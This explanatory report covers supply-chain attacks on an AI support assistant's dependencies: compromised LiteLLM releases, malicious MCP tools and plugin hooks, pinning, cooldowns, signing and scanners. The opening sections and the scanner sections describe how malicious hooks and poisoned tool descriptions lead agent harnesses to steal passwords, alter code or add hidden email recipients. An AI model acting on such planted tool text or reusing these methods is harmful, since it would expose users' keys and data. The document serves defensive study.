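The researchers prepared 40 attacks, including stealing passwords and altering source code. They ran each one in 25 combinations of harness and model, using isolated environments with made-up data. The attacks achieved their full effect in 770 of the 1,000 runs. Success rates across the seven harnesses ranged from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on Hermes. None of the harnesses explicitly blocked a run. Attacks that needed remote control of the machine succeeded less often, averaging about 42%, partly because of restrictions on networks and files.

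Li and colleagues measured the 77% success rate assuming that the victim had already installed the plugin and accepted the update. They did not measure how often either happens, so the rate is not an estimate of how likely an attack is for an ordinary user.

They also compared two kinds of hook on 50 targets in Claude Code. Hooks that ran the harmful command themselves succeeded 46 times. Hooks that only gave the model a malicious tool description succeeded 28 times, since the model still had to act on it. That explains only part of the difference, because in 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started.

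### Why scanners are a weak substitute for approval

A company might scan every new version automatically instead of asking a person to approve it. Hu and colleagues tested this with malicious tools written by AI models. They chose 13 harmful behaviours, such as stealing files, deleting records and slowing down the agent. A checking program ran each tool in a controlled environment and rejected it if it didn't work or was too similar to earlier ones. This produced 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. They then added the malicious code to 5,727 real tools and ran 130 of these by hand, all of which still did their advertised job.

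Each working malicious tool cost between one and three cents to make with commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

VirusTotal missed almost all the malicious tools. Six scanners used together caught about 92% of the altered real tools when a warning from any one scanner counted as an alarm. But they also flagged about two thirds of 1,147 repositories of apparently harmless tools. The researchers inspected 200 of these flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour. Many of the altered tools might therefore have set off an alarm before anyone altered them.

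Scanners had similar trouble with hooks. Li and colleagues tested three scanners on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. None raised a false alarm, but together they missed 19 of the malicious plugins. Microsoft Defender, a widely used antivirus program, missed all 40.

### Asking for approval again

When the company approves a tool, the runtime can store a hash of its name, description and inputs. It can recompute the hash at every connection and, if anything has changed, disable the tool until someone has compared the old and new text. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), MCP-Scan offers this kind of pinning and also scans descriptions for hidden instructions. The registry census proposes that registries keep versions of tool definitions and publish the differences in a form that software can read. It also proposes requiring new consent when a server moves to a different host.

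Li and colleagues recommend asking for approval of each changed hook separately. They reason from the way their attack works that its success rate would fall from 92% to zero if a new hook could not inherit the plugin's earlier approval, because the hook would not load. A user who approved the new hook without reading it would still let the attack in.

Reviewing changes causes frequent interruptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive versions and found that their developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. If the support assistant used 20 such tools, the company could expect to review six or seven modified descriptions and replace four or five tools. While the mail tool waited for approval, the bakery could not get its bill by email. Someone who has approved many harmless changes may also stop reading new ones carefully.

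*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which measured changes in a registry over 89 days, recommends tying approval to the exact content and checking every server periodically. It found that rechecking only the servers that have changed before, which could save the company time, leaves too many descriptions unchecked.

### Signed tool definitions

A publisher can sign a tool's definition, and a hash of its code, with a private key. The company records the matching public key when it approves the tool and rejects any later version without a valid signature. An intruder who takes over the server but doesn't have the key can't replace the definition unnoticed. For this to work, publishers have to guard their keys and have a safe way to replace lost ones, and the company has to do without tools from publishers who don't sign.

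A signature does not protect against a dishonest publisher. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed version 1.0.16. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested a signed tool that read text from scanned documents. Hidden code saved documents from earlier requests and added them to the next request to the tool's usual text-recognition service, which was not permitted to see them. A Meta defence, which limits the files and destinations a tool can use, blocked direct transfers to unapproved addresses at its stronger settings, but it let the hidden documents through in every trial at every setting.

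Aun and colleagues propose running each request in a fresh copy of the tool. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, and the system deletes the copy afterwards. In 153 attack runs, they detected no unauthorized disclosure. A request that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which a customer waiting for an LLM would hardly notice.

Setting up the permissions could take much more effort, because somebody has to label the documents and decide what each destination may receive. The design also doesn't prevent harmful commands to a permitted service, which would probably include adding a blind copy to an otherwise legitimate email.

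### Narrow permissions

The company can also limit what a plugin can do, so that a bad change causes less damage even if nobody notices it. It could run the mail plugin as a separate process that can't read the provider keys or the database password, and give it a mail login that can send messages but not read the mailbox. It could also configure the mail service to reject any recipient who isn't in the company's customer records. This check would have stopped the blind copies from `postmark-mcp`, because it would have run after the plugin changed the message.

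The company could also replace `send_email` with its own narrower tool, `email_bill`, which accepts only an invoice number. The company's code would find the invoice, confirm that it belonged to the bakery and look up the address on file. A changed description in another plugin could still cause the model to send a bill at the wrong time, but the bill would go only to the address on file.

Hu and colleagues warn that such rules are hard to get right, because loose ones leave the agent exposed and strict ones make harmless tools less useful. With `email_bill`, the bakery's employee couldn't have the June bill sent to a new accountant until someone added the accountant's address to the account. The company would also have to write and maintain the tool itself, and update its permissions whenever customers needed something new.

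## Pinning versions and waiting before upgrading

Many people who installed a malicious version of LiteLLM in 2026 never decided to upgrade. Their build pipelines fetched the newest release, or their servers restarted and pulled a new image. The billing company can prevent this by pinning its components, so that a new version arrives only when somebody requests it. It can also wait a few days before each upgrade, which gives other people time to find malware. Both measures work only for components the company installs itself. They can't prevent changes on a remote tool server, and even with a dated model snapshot, the provider still controls the systems that run the model.

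### What each kind of pin leaves open

The loosest way for the company to specify its gateway library's version is an open-ended range, such as `litellm>=1.80`. Every fresh install then gets the newest release, regardless of who published it.

Pinning an exact version, such as `litellm==1.106.2`, fixes only LiteLLM's own version number. Where LiteLLM accepts a range of versions for a package it depends on, the installer will still pick the newest one allowed. The version number also doesn't identify a particular file, because a PyPI release can contain several files for different operating systems and Python versions, and its publisher can add another later. PyPI limits additions to old releases, but the company can still install the same version and get a file it has never tested.

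A lock file closes both gaps because it also covers transitive dependencies and records file hashes. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the hash isn't in the lock file. Lock files can be long. When the programmer Willison (2026) tried pip's new lock command on two of his own programs, it produced 519 lines. PyPI warns that an older command, `pip freeze`, doesn't create a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

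The lock file covers only what the package installer fetches, which excludes Python itself and the operating system's libraries. A container image includes both, and the company can pin the whole image by requesting it by digest, a hash of its contents. Requesting it by tag isn't enough, because the publisher can move any tag to a different image, even one that looks like an exact version, such as `v1.107.0`. Cornelißen reports that even `main-stable` led to a malicious LiteLLM image on October 21.

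Tags in Git, the system that stores most source code, have the same weakness, and the attackers exploited it in March to spread their altered Trivy build step. Trend Micro reports that they moved 76 of the step's 77 tags, slightly more than BoostSecurity counts, and all seven tags of a companion step. A pipeline that requested the step by its commit identifier, which Git computes from the code, would have kept using the old code. PyPI and Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026) recommend commit identifiers for this reason.

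| What the company specifies | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A range | `litellm>=1.80` | LiteLLM and every package it needs |
| An exact version | `litellm==1.106.2` | The packages LiteLLM needs, and which of the release's files the installer picks |
| A lock file with hashes | Version and hashes for every package | Python, the operating system and anything the application downloads while running |
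| An image digest | A hash in place of a tag | Anything the container downloads while running |
| A commit identifier | A hash in place of a Git tag | Anything the code at that commit downloads |

The last row matters for scanners. If a pinned build step downloads the newest scanner every time it runs, the scanner can still change.

### A lock file made during an attack

A lock file keeps out only changes made after it was created, so it matters when it is created. Suppose a programmer at the billing company had refreshed the lock file at noon UTC on October 21 to get the latest bug fixes. The tool would have chosen LiteLLM 1.107.0 and recorded the hash of the malicious file. Every laptop and build server that used the lock file would then have checked its download against that hash, found a match and installed the malware.

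After PyPI removed the release, new installs from this lock file would have failed. But a company that keeps its own copies of packages, as many do to speed up builds, could have kept installing the removed release. One way to check a locked release is to compare its recorded hash with one from another source. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes of the PyPI and Docker releases it had audited.

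Some installation commands update the lock file if it doesn't match the project's requirements. The company's build servers should therefore use a command that installs exactly what the lock file lists and fails if there is a mismatch, such as `npm ci` for JavaScript.

A lock file also protects only the project it belongs to. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the March malware reached its researcher's computer through an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor. The plugin needed LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest version. Lock files in all of FutureSearch's own applications would not have prevented this.

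### The chance of installing a malicious release

In March, PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time were unpinned. It bases this on LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, which comes to about 258,000 in 152 minutes. People downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times, or 46% of that number.

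The same calculation gives about 28% for October, when the release was available for 104 minutes and, according to Martin, Wiz counted 49,000 downloads. More users may have started to pin versions or wait before upgrading by then. But LiteLLM's usual traffic may also have changed since March, and Wiz may count downloads differently from PyPI.

Suppose the company doesn't pin LiteLLM, and its build servers install the library afresh ten times a day on average, at random times. The March exposure window lasted 2.53 hours, so the expected number of installs within it is:

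*10 × 2.53 ÷ 24 = 1.06*

If the installs are independent, the chance of at least one malicious install is 1 − e^(−1.06), or about 65%. If the company uses a lock file and refreshes it once a week at a random time, the chance is 2.53 ÷ 168, or about 1.5%. If it also refuses releases less than three days old, the chance is zero, because PyPI had removed the malicious versions long before they reached that age.

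The next table repeats the calculation for other attacks. PyPI gives the time for `telnyx`, PyTorchKR gives the times for October, and Heffner's *Patch fast let it bake* gives a rough time for axios, a popular JavaScript package that attackers altered in March 2026.

| Malicious release | Exposure window | Ten fresh installs a day | One upgrade a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM in March | 2 h 32 min | 65% | 1.5% |
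| `telnyx` | 3 h 42 min | 79% | 2.2% |
| axios | About 3 h | 71% | 1.8% |
| LiteLLM in October, PyPI | 1 h 44 min | 51% | 1.0% |
| LiteLLM in October, images | 2 h 34 min | 66% | 1.5% |

These chances are for a single attack. If attackers altered ten of the assistant's packages in a year, and each stayed compromised for as long as LiteLLM did in March, a company that upgraded weekly would have about a 14% chance of installing at least one malicious release.

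Real installs don't happen at random times. The March release was available from late morning to early afternoon in Germany and before dawn in California. If all ten daily installs took place during a ten-hour German working day, the chance that at least one picked up the release would rise to about 92%. A Californian company that built software only in office hours would have avoided the attack.

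### Why pinning only direct dependencies can backfire

Security guides often advise developers to pin their direct dependencies to exact versions. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this advice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects on GitHub. They used an undocumented npm feature to work out which packages each project would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then replaced the version ranges for each project's direct dependencies with exact versions and repeated the calculation.

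They counted the floating dependencies in both versions of each project. A dependency is floating when one package accepts a range of versions of another, which means a malicious release could be installed automatically. Pinning reduced the average only from 432 to 428. A project controls the ranges in its own list, but most of the ranges are in the packages it installs. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

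The effect depended on how many packages a project had. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by:

*−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of packages)*

This comes to −0.19 for a project with 50 packages, or about 17% fewer floating dependencies, and +0.12 for one with 2,000 packages, or about 13% more. He et al. put the turning point at 498 packages (the rounded figures above give a slightly lower number), and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

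Pinning can increase the number of installed packages because npm can install several versions of the same package side by side. Suppose the assistant's chat window and a calendar component use the same date library. The company accepts any version from 2.1 up to 3.0, and the component accepts any from 2.3 up to 3.0. Npm can install one copy, such as version 2.5, for both. If the company pins version 2.1, npm has to install 2.1 for the chat window and 2.5 for the calendar. Each copy brings its own dependencies, usually specified as version ranges, so an attacker has more places to get in.

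Most other package managers must find a single version of each package that works for everything that depends on it. He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to achieve little with these package managers, but not to make matters worse. Pinning should therefore not make matters worse for the assistant's Python code, though it might for its chat window.

The study counts possible routes and treats them as equally likely targets, so it doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed. It also assumes that nobody updates a pinned package during the year. On that assumption, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7 per project. A company that pinned its packages but upgraded them every month would do better.

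The paper's results aren't evidence against lock files, despite its title, because lock files fix the versions of transitive dependencies as well as direct ones. The paper recommends that application developers keep a lock file with their code, and 44% of the GitHub projects had one. Library developers can't protect their users this way, because npm ignores a library's lock file when someone installs the library as a dependency.

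The researchers also simulated a joint effort in which the maintainers of a few important packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update before passing it on. The simulated attacker took over one of the 1,000 most influential packages in a network of 1.57 million, which affected 1.9% of npm downloads on average. With 20 well-chosen packages taking part, the average damage fell by 12%, and with 100 it fell by 30%. If these maintainers could also have pinned their transitive dependencies for their users, which would require a change to npm, the damage would have fallen by 51% with 20 packages and 76% with 100. These are best cases, since the simulated maintainers reviewed updates instantly and never missed malware.

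He et al. note that this debate rests on the assumption that malicious updates stay undetected for a long time. They cite an older study in which malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for a few hours, and waiting a few days before upgrading can give substantial protection against attacks that short.

### How cooldowns work

A cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. PyPI publishes the upload time of every file, so the installer can exclude recent files before it chooses a version. Willison tried this with pip in April 2026, three days after he published version 0.31 of a program. He asked for a version at least four days old and got 0.30.

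PyPI advises programmers to set the cooldown for their whole computer, so that it applies every time they run the installer. Such a setting could have kept the March malware off FutureSearch's computer, but a project's lock file could not have done so.

Nesbitt keeps a survey of which tools support cooldowns, current to autumn 2026.

| Used for | Support |
|---|---|
| Python | uv, pip and Poetry |
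| JavaScript | npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun; Deno when updating |
| Ruby | Bundler |
| Rust | Cargo, only as an experimental option |
| Go, PHP and Dart | Under discussion |
| Java and Swift | No discussion found |

Some services that propose upgrades automatically also have cooldowns. GitHub's Dependabot began waiting three days by default in July 2026. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days in its own service, and customers can't change this.

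Cooldowns don't catch every malicious release. A cooldown in pip doesn't apply to container images, so it would not have stopped LiteLLM's malicious images in October. Bundler doesn't apply the cooldown to versions already in the lock file, so it would not stop a malicious release that a colleague without a cooldown had added to that file.

Git tags are another weak point because they can have more than one date. For GitHub build steps, Dependabot uses the date of the tagged commit, so, as Nesbitt points out, code committed 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown. Git also accepts whatever date the committer's computer supplies, so an attacker can make new code look old.

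A very short cooldown may not be enough. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, waits two hours before automatically updating extensions. Two hours is longer than the October release stayed on PyPI, but shorter than the March one did.

The usual evidence for longer cooldowns comes from William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks in November 2025. InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* quotes his finding that eight of the ten had exposure windows of less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have stopped those eight, and a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one of the ten. With so few attacks, the true share of short ones could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, even if the sample were random. A list of known attacks also tends to leave out the ones that stay hidden longest.

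### When the new release is a security fix

A cooldown also delays legitimate releases, including those that fix known flaws. Savio argues in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* that for most companies this delay does more harm than the cooldown prevents. An old version with an announced flaw is known to be dangerous, while a new version usually isn't.

Savio also describes how a cooldown can conflict with a security check. A company might use uv with a cooldown to choose package versions and pip-audit to check them for known flaws. When a package's maintainers announce a flaw and publish the fix, pip-audit rejects the old version while uv hides the new one. The build then fails until the cooldown ends or somebody makes an exception.

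To compare the two risks, Savio assumes that each year people announce 25 flaws in a typical service's packages. With an eight-day cooldown, the service runs with each flaw for eight days instead of one. The model also assumes 0.1 malicious releases a year that the service might install, and calculates that the cooldown cuts the chance of installing one before its discovery from 34.1% to 19.6%. Dividing the extra days of exposure by the number of attacks prevented gives:

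*25 × (8 − 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.145) ≈ 12,000*

The cooldown is worthwhile only if one successful attack would do as much harm as 12,000 days of running with a known flaw. Savio thinks this is true of few companies, but says the inputs are guesses and the figure could be half that or more than double.

The attack rate matters most here. LiteLLM users faced two malicious releases in 2026 from that package alone. With a rate of 2 a year instead of 0.1, the break-even point falls to about 600, or about 350 with a three-day cooldown. LiteLLM had an exceptionally bad year, so most companies will be somewhere between these figures and Savio's. The theft of provider keys and database passwords could easily be worse than 350 days with a typical flaw, since the application may not use the flawed part of the package.

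In the model, every security fix also waits out the cooldown. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. If all 25 fixes arrived this way, the cooldown would add almost no exposure. Savio replies that none of the main Python installers makes this exception automatically, so programmers have to make it themselves. With uv, they can exempt a package, but people rarely remove exemptions later, so the most important packages may end up with no cooldown. Cargo's experimental design avoids this problem because the programmer approves only one version and the lock file records the choice.

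Automatic exceptions depend on a public warning. LiteLLM released the fix for its SQL injection flaw before it announced the flaw, so a tool could not have recognized the fix as a security update until the announcement. Most attackers didn't know about the flaw before then either, which reduces the risk from this delay.

Savio prefers to install new versions immediately and run them for a while on a test system. This works well for finding ordinary bugs, but it would have been a poor defence against the malware in LiteLLM, which would have stolen any keys on the test system. Savio also relies on hashes to stop malicious releases, but a hash taken from a new malicious release will match that release.

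Savio does accept a one-day cooldown, because it adds no delay for a company that checks for flaws once a day. A one-day wait would have been long enough to avoid every attack in the table of exposure windows. In Savio's model, a 14-day cooldown is better for services such as identity systems, where a break-in would be especially damaging.

The billing company could refresh its lock file once a week with a three-day cooldown and let announced security fixes through sooner. It would also need to update its image digests by hand, with the same wait.

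### Attacks that outlast the wait

Some attackers wait months or years. InfoQ cites a backdoor in a set of WordPress plugins that lay dormant for eight months before it became active on 400,000 websites. It also cites an attacker who spent two years gaining the trust of the maintainers of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. A cooldown would not have had to cover those two years, because they came before the malicious release. But a 14-day cooldown would still have been too short, because the release was public for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer investigated why logins had become slightly slower.

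OSV published its record of `postmark-mcp` nine days after the malicious version came out, so a company with a seven-day cooldown could have installed that version two days before the record appeared.

Extending the cooldown brings diminishing returns. In Savio's model, doubling it from 7 to 14 days lowers the chance of installing a malicious release from 21% to 16%, and extending it to 30 days lowers the chance only to 12%. The model assumes that one attack in five takes two months on average to discover, and no practical cooldown would stop most of those.

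Sonatype argues in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a package's age is weak evidence of its safety, and recommends checking each release for unusual behaviour instead. Sonatype, which sells a product that does this, still accepts a short cooldown as one layer of protection, and a company can use both.

### Who finds malware if everyone waits

A cooldown helps only if somebody else examines the new release in the meantime. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people with cooldowns rely on everyone else to install new releases first and get hacked. insanitybit (2025) makes the related objection in *on dependency cooldowns* that the ten exposure windows in Woodruff's count come from a time when few people waited, and nobody knows how long the attacks would have lasted if everyone had.

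The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found it while testing a plugin. He was not looking for malware. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) credits the discovery to the attackers' own bug, which crashed the computer. McMahon then used Anthropic's Claude to investigate. Willison quotes Claude's finding that a fresh download from PyPI contained the malicious file, along with its advice to report this to PyPI's security team immediately. If McMahon's installer had used a three-day cooldown, someone else would have had to find the malware, and a version without the bug could have stayed up for longer.

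The evidence from October is less clear. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release about 80 minutes after it appeared, but Jensen and Wang don't say who noticed it. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) came out 18 minutes after PyPI stopped distributing the release, so Socket, a security company that scans packages, had probably begun its analysis while PyPI was still distributing it. Singh published a detailed analysis for another security company, SafeDep, the same day. Professionals were therefore examining the release within hours, but a victim may still have been the one who alerted LiteLLM.

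Other attacks show that scanners can find malware without waiting for a victim. According to Heffner, Socket flagged the malicious axios release within about six minutes. Koi Security's monitoring software found the hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp`. Scanning companies can download new packages as soon as they appear, so they would still find malware even if every ordinary user waited.

A malicious release can remain available after it is detected. The axios release stayed up for about three hours despite the early alarm. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and automatically quarantines a package when it receives enough of them. It quarantined `telnyx` this way, but only nearly two hours after the first report. A cooldown also protects the people who use it while a reported release is still available.

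If everyone waited before upgrading, the attacks most likely to go undetected longer would be those that scanners miss and victims notice, as may have been the case with the LiteLLM attack in March. Waiting is already less reliable for little-used packages because, as Savio points out, a week without complaints is almost no evidence of safety if nobody is watching the package.

Paterson proposes moving the wait to the registry, which would hold each upload in a queue before anyone could install it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and users would be protected without configuring anything. Some distributors already do something similar. Nesbitt reports that gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address that delays new releases by 48 hours, and that Debian, a Linux distribution, usually keeps new packages in its "unstable" collection for 2 to 10 days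 before moving them to the next one. A queue for everyone would also delay urgent security fixes, so the registry would need a way to let some releases skip it, which attackers would also try to use.

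## Reviewing a release before installing it

Waiting a few days gives other people time to find malware in a new release, but the billing company still has to check how the release will affect its own support assistant. Any library in the assistant's process can read the provider keys, so in principle the company should review every release carefully, but it installs far too many packages to do that. It can review the gateway library, the vector store and the mail plugin by hand and rely on quicker automatic checks for the rest.

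### The reason for the upgrade and the release notes

The reviewer should first ask why the company wants the new version. Suppose the assistant runs LiteLLM 1.94.0, and the company wants to move to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 before its current model is retired. LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* release notes list support for Opus 5, which is a good reason to upgrade. A fix for a known flaw is also a good reason. If the only reason is that a newer version exists, the upgrade can probably wait.

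Next, the reviewer checks the release notes for changes that affect a protection. Version 1.95.0 stopped enforcing users' personal budgets on team keys, which several people share. Suppose a company gives each employee a personal limit of $50 and a team key a budget of $2,000. Under 1.94.0, an employee's requests on the team key would have stopped at $50. Under 1.95.0, that employee, or someone using the employee's stolen login, could spend the whole $2,000 unless the team had also set a limit for each member. The support assistant uses only the library and has no such budgets, so its reviewer can ignore this change.

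Some changes weaken monitoring without changing a safeguard. LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* notes list several kinds of record that the gateway no longer sends, including records of what guardrails did. If a company's alarm counted blocked requests from those records, the count would drop to zero, and someone might mistake that for an improvement. The same release changed the format of some error messages, so code that recognized those errors by their old format would have stopped recognizing them.

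Release notes cover only the changes the maintainers know about. In July 2026, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 moved some instructions to a different place in requests that Anthropic's Claude Code sent through Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct, but the provider could reuse less of its earlier work, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, its testing and review had missed the problem, so the maintainers could hardly have warned users in the release notes.

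### What a package comparison would have shown

The reviewer then compares the package with the previous release and with the public source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, recommends downloading the package without its dependencies, unpacking it and comparing it with the tagged source on GitHub. The reviewer should download a wheel, Python's ready-to-install format, because unpacking it doesn't run any code, whereas pip may run code from a source archive just to read its metadata.

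Every wheel contains a `RECORD` file, which lists its other files with their sizes and hashes. Comparing the `RECORD` files of two releases takes seconds and shows which files are new. The table uses details from Snyk for March and Singh for October.

| Malicious release | What a comparison would have shown |
|---|---|
| 1.82.7 | A `proxy_server.py` that differed from the copy on GitHub |
| 1.82.8 | The same difference, and a new 34,628-byte file, `litellm_init.pth` |
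| 1.107.0, wheels | Three new files: `cook.pth` (12 bytes), `cook.py` (22,252 bytes) and `sitecustomize.py` (25,509 bytes) |
| 1.107.0, source archive | One added line in `pyproject.toml` |

Any reviewer should have questioned the new startup files. A `.pth` file normally lists a few folders, so the size of a 34-kilobyte one is suspicious in itself. Version 1.82.7 was harder to catch because it added no file. Comparing its `proxy_server.py` with the previous release would have shown the malicious lines mixed with any legitimate changes, and comparing it with the copy on GitHub would have isolated them.

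Comparing a package with its source can also turn up confusing but harmless differences. The 1.107.0 tag pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. Singh found that the source archive matched a different commit, made nearly two hours later, except for five edited files. Four of the edits added a harmless line that clean releases also contained, and the fifth introduced the malware. A reviewer who had compared earlier LiteLLM releases would have recognized the four harmless edits and could have focused on the fifth.

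Compiled code is harder to compare. Part of the LiteLLM package is written in Rust and compiled into machine code, which few people can read. The October malware was in Python files, but an attacker could hide malicious code in the compiled part. The reviewer could rebuild that part from the public source and compare hashes, but this works only if the same source always produces an identical file, which many build systems don't guarantee.

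The reviewer's unpacking tool may show different files from those the installer uses. A wheel is a ZIP archive, and the installer uv unpacked some specially built archives differently from many other Python installers. An attacker could have used this difference to show a reviewer harmless files while installing malicious ones. PyPI now rejects such archives and has no evidence that anyone exploited the difference on its site.

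### Dependencies, permissions and advisories

Comparing the old and new lock files shows which packages the upgrade would add. Each one gives another publisher a way to run code in the assistant. In October this comparison would probably not have revealed the attack, because the attacker put the malware in LiteLLM's own package. Singh found that the two companion packages it required were clean.

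The reviewer also checks what the new version can do that the old one couldn't. For the mail plugin, this could be a new tool or hook. Python libraries don't declare the permissions they need, so for the gateway the reviewer has to search the changed code for new network addresses, system commands and places where it reads passwords. A search for addresses would not have found `litellm.dev` in `cook.py`, because the attacker had compressed and encoded the code. But a library that decodes a long block of text and runs the result is suspicious enough to reject the release.

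Advisories, or public warnings about known flaws, may apply to both the old and new versions. A company that upgraded its gateway server to 1.83.7 to fix the SQL injection flaw still had another serious flaw. In some configurations, an attacker without a login could reach protected management functions by altering the `Host` header, the part of a web request that names the site. LiteLLM fixed this in 1.84.0. For operators who couldn't upgrade at once, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) suggests putting software in front of the gateway to check the header. The support assistant doesn't run the gateway server, so its reviewer can set both flaws aside.

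A version with no advisory may still have a severe flaw. LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before it publishes the fix and the warning, because it expects attackers to use AI agents to work out the flaw from a public fix. Until publication, users of the public versions run the flawed code without knowing it.

### Who approves the upgrade

Someone other than the person who proposed the upgrade should approve it. For the gateway, this could be the person responsible for the provider keys. The October attack showed that two approvals give little protection if one attacker holds both people's tokens, so it helps to require the approver to touch a physical security key.

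The approval should cover the hash of the reviewed file as well as the version number, because a publisher can add files to a recent release. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison quotes, but if a company reviews a release on its third day, the publisher can still add files after the review.

Mozilla.ai's guide also suggests a private mirror, a company-run copy of the registry that offers only approved versions. This protects laptops and forgotten scripts as well as the assistant, as long as they all install from the mirror. Somebody has to approve urgent fixes quickly, or the mirror will delay them.

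### How trusted publishing and signatures work

A package comparison shows what is in a file. Trusted publishing and signatures help establish where it came from.

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived PyPI token that the attackers stole in March. The project's owners tell PyPI which repository and which build workflow (a file of instructions for the pipeline) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement naming the repository and the workflow. The workflow sends this statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature. If the names match those the owners registered, PyPI issues an upload token that soon expires. PyPI points out that a thief would have to use such a token immediately.

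Signatures let users check that a file hasn't changed since the project signed it. A project can sign every release with the same private key, but then it has to protect that key. LiteLLM signed its container images this way and replaced the key two days after the October attack.

On November 15, LiteLLM switched to keyless signing. The workflow creates a new key pair for each signature and sends a certificate service a statement from GitHub that identifies the workflow. The service issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow's name. The workflow then signs the file's hash, discards the private key and records the signature in a public log. To check the file, a user recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate names the expected workflow. Without that last check, a file signed by an attacker's own workflow would pass.

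A provenance attestation is a statement, signed in the same way, of which source and build system produced the package. PyPI can publish attestations alongside a project's files, so users can notice when a release did not come from the usual workflow.

### What provenance would have shown in March and October

In March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM directly to PyPI with the stolen token, so they couldn't have produced a genuine attestation from LiteLLM's workflow. A missing attestation would have been a clear warning if every earlier release had carried one. But the earlier, legitimate releases probably had no attestation either, because LiteLLM still published with a stored token at the time, and Dholakia and Jaff were still describing trusted publishing as a plan after the attack.

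The October attacker used stolen developer accounts to publish the malicious release through the official pipeline, with a genuine signature. Mozilla.ai's guide, published after the March attack, had wrongly said that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package.

Keyless signing would not have helped in October. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the command LiteLLM gives users to check an image from December. The command accepts a signature from the release workflow on the main branch of `project-releaser`, the repository that the attacker altered, according to Jensen and Wang. If someone altered that branch again, the resulting images would pass the check.

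A fuller attestation might have exposed the attack by naming the repository that supplied the code. A program that compared it with earlier attestations would have detected `Berri-AI/litellm` in place of `BerriAI/litellm`, although a person could easily have missed the hyphen. However, the attacker controlled the workflow and might have been able to falsify any details it reported.

Provenance can prove that a particular workflow produced a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the code is harmless or that the people who started and approved the build were who they appeared to be.

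### How well scanners detect malicious packages

Many companies will leave most of this work to scanners. A vulnerability scanner compares version numbers with lists of known flaws, so it can't detect a malicious release that nobody has reported. A malware scanner examines the code for suspicious behaviour.

The earlier tests of malicious tools and plugins give some idea of how well malware scanners work. Suppose the billing company installs 500 new releases a year, and one of them is malicious. The six scanners that Hu and colleagues ran together would very probably catch it, but they flagged about two thirds of harmless repositories, so the company would also have to investigate about 330 false alarms. The three scanners that Li and colleagues tested would have about an even chance of catching it. They raised no false alarms in the test, but they might still raise some for the company.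 A scanner that wrongly flags 7% of harmless plugins would flag none in a sample of 40 about one time in twenty. At 7%, the company would have about 35 false alarms a year.

Neither test included altered releases of established Python packages. Scanners may do better on those because they can compare a new release with the previous one and examine unexpected files such as `cook.pth`.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce seven or eight false alarms daily, not counting those from new releases of existing projects. PyPI relies on outside researchers who scan packages and on ordinary users, who sent 13 reports about LiteLLM in March.

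A scanner is also a third-party component. The March attack on LiteLLM began with an altered scanner, so the company should run its scanners where they can't read any keys.

### Versions chosen by coding assistants

Programmers increasingly let AI coding assistants list the packages an application needs, and the assistants may also choose the versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 Python programming tasks from Stack Overflow. They asked the models to specify versions either in a comment beside each library or in a requirements file.

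| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries given a version in comments | 27% | 95% |
| Libraries given a version in a requirements file | 6% | 59% |
| Tasks with at least one version that had a known vulnerability, among tasks with versions | 37% | 56% |
| Vulnerable versions rated critical or high in severity | 63% | 75% |
| Cases where the flaw was public before the model's knowledge cutoff | 72% | 91% |

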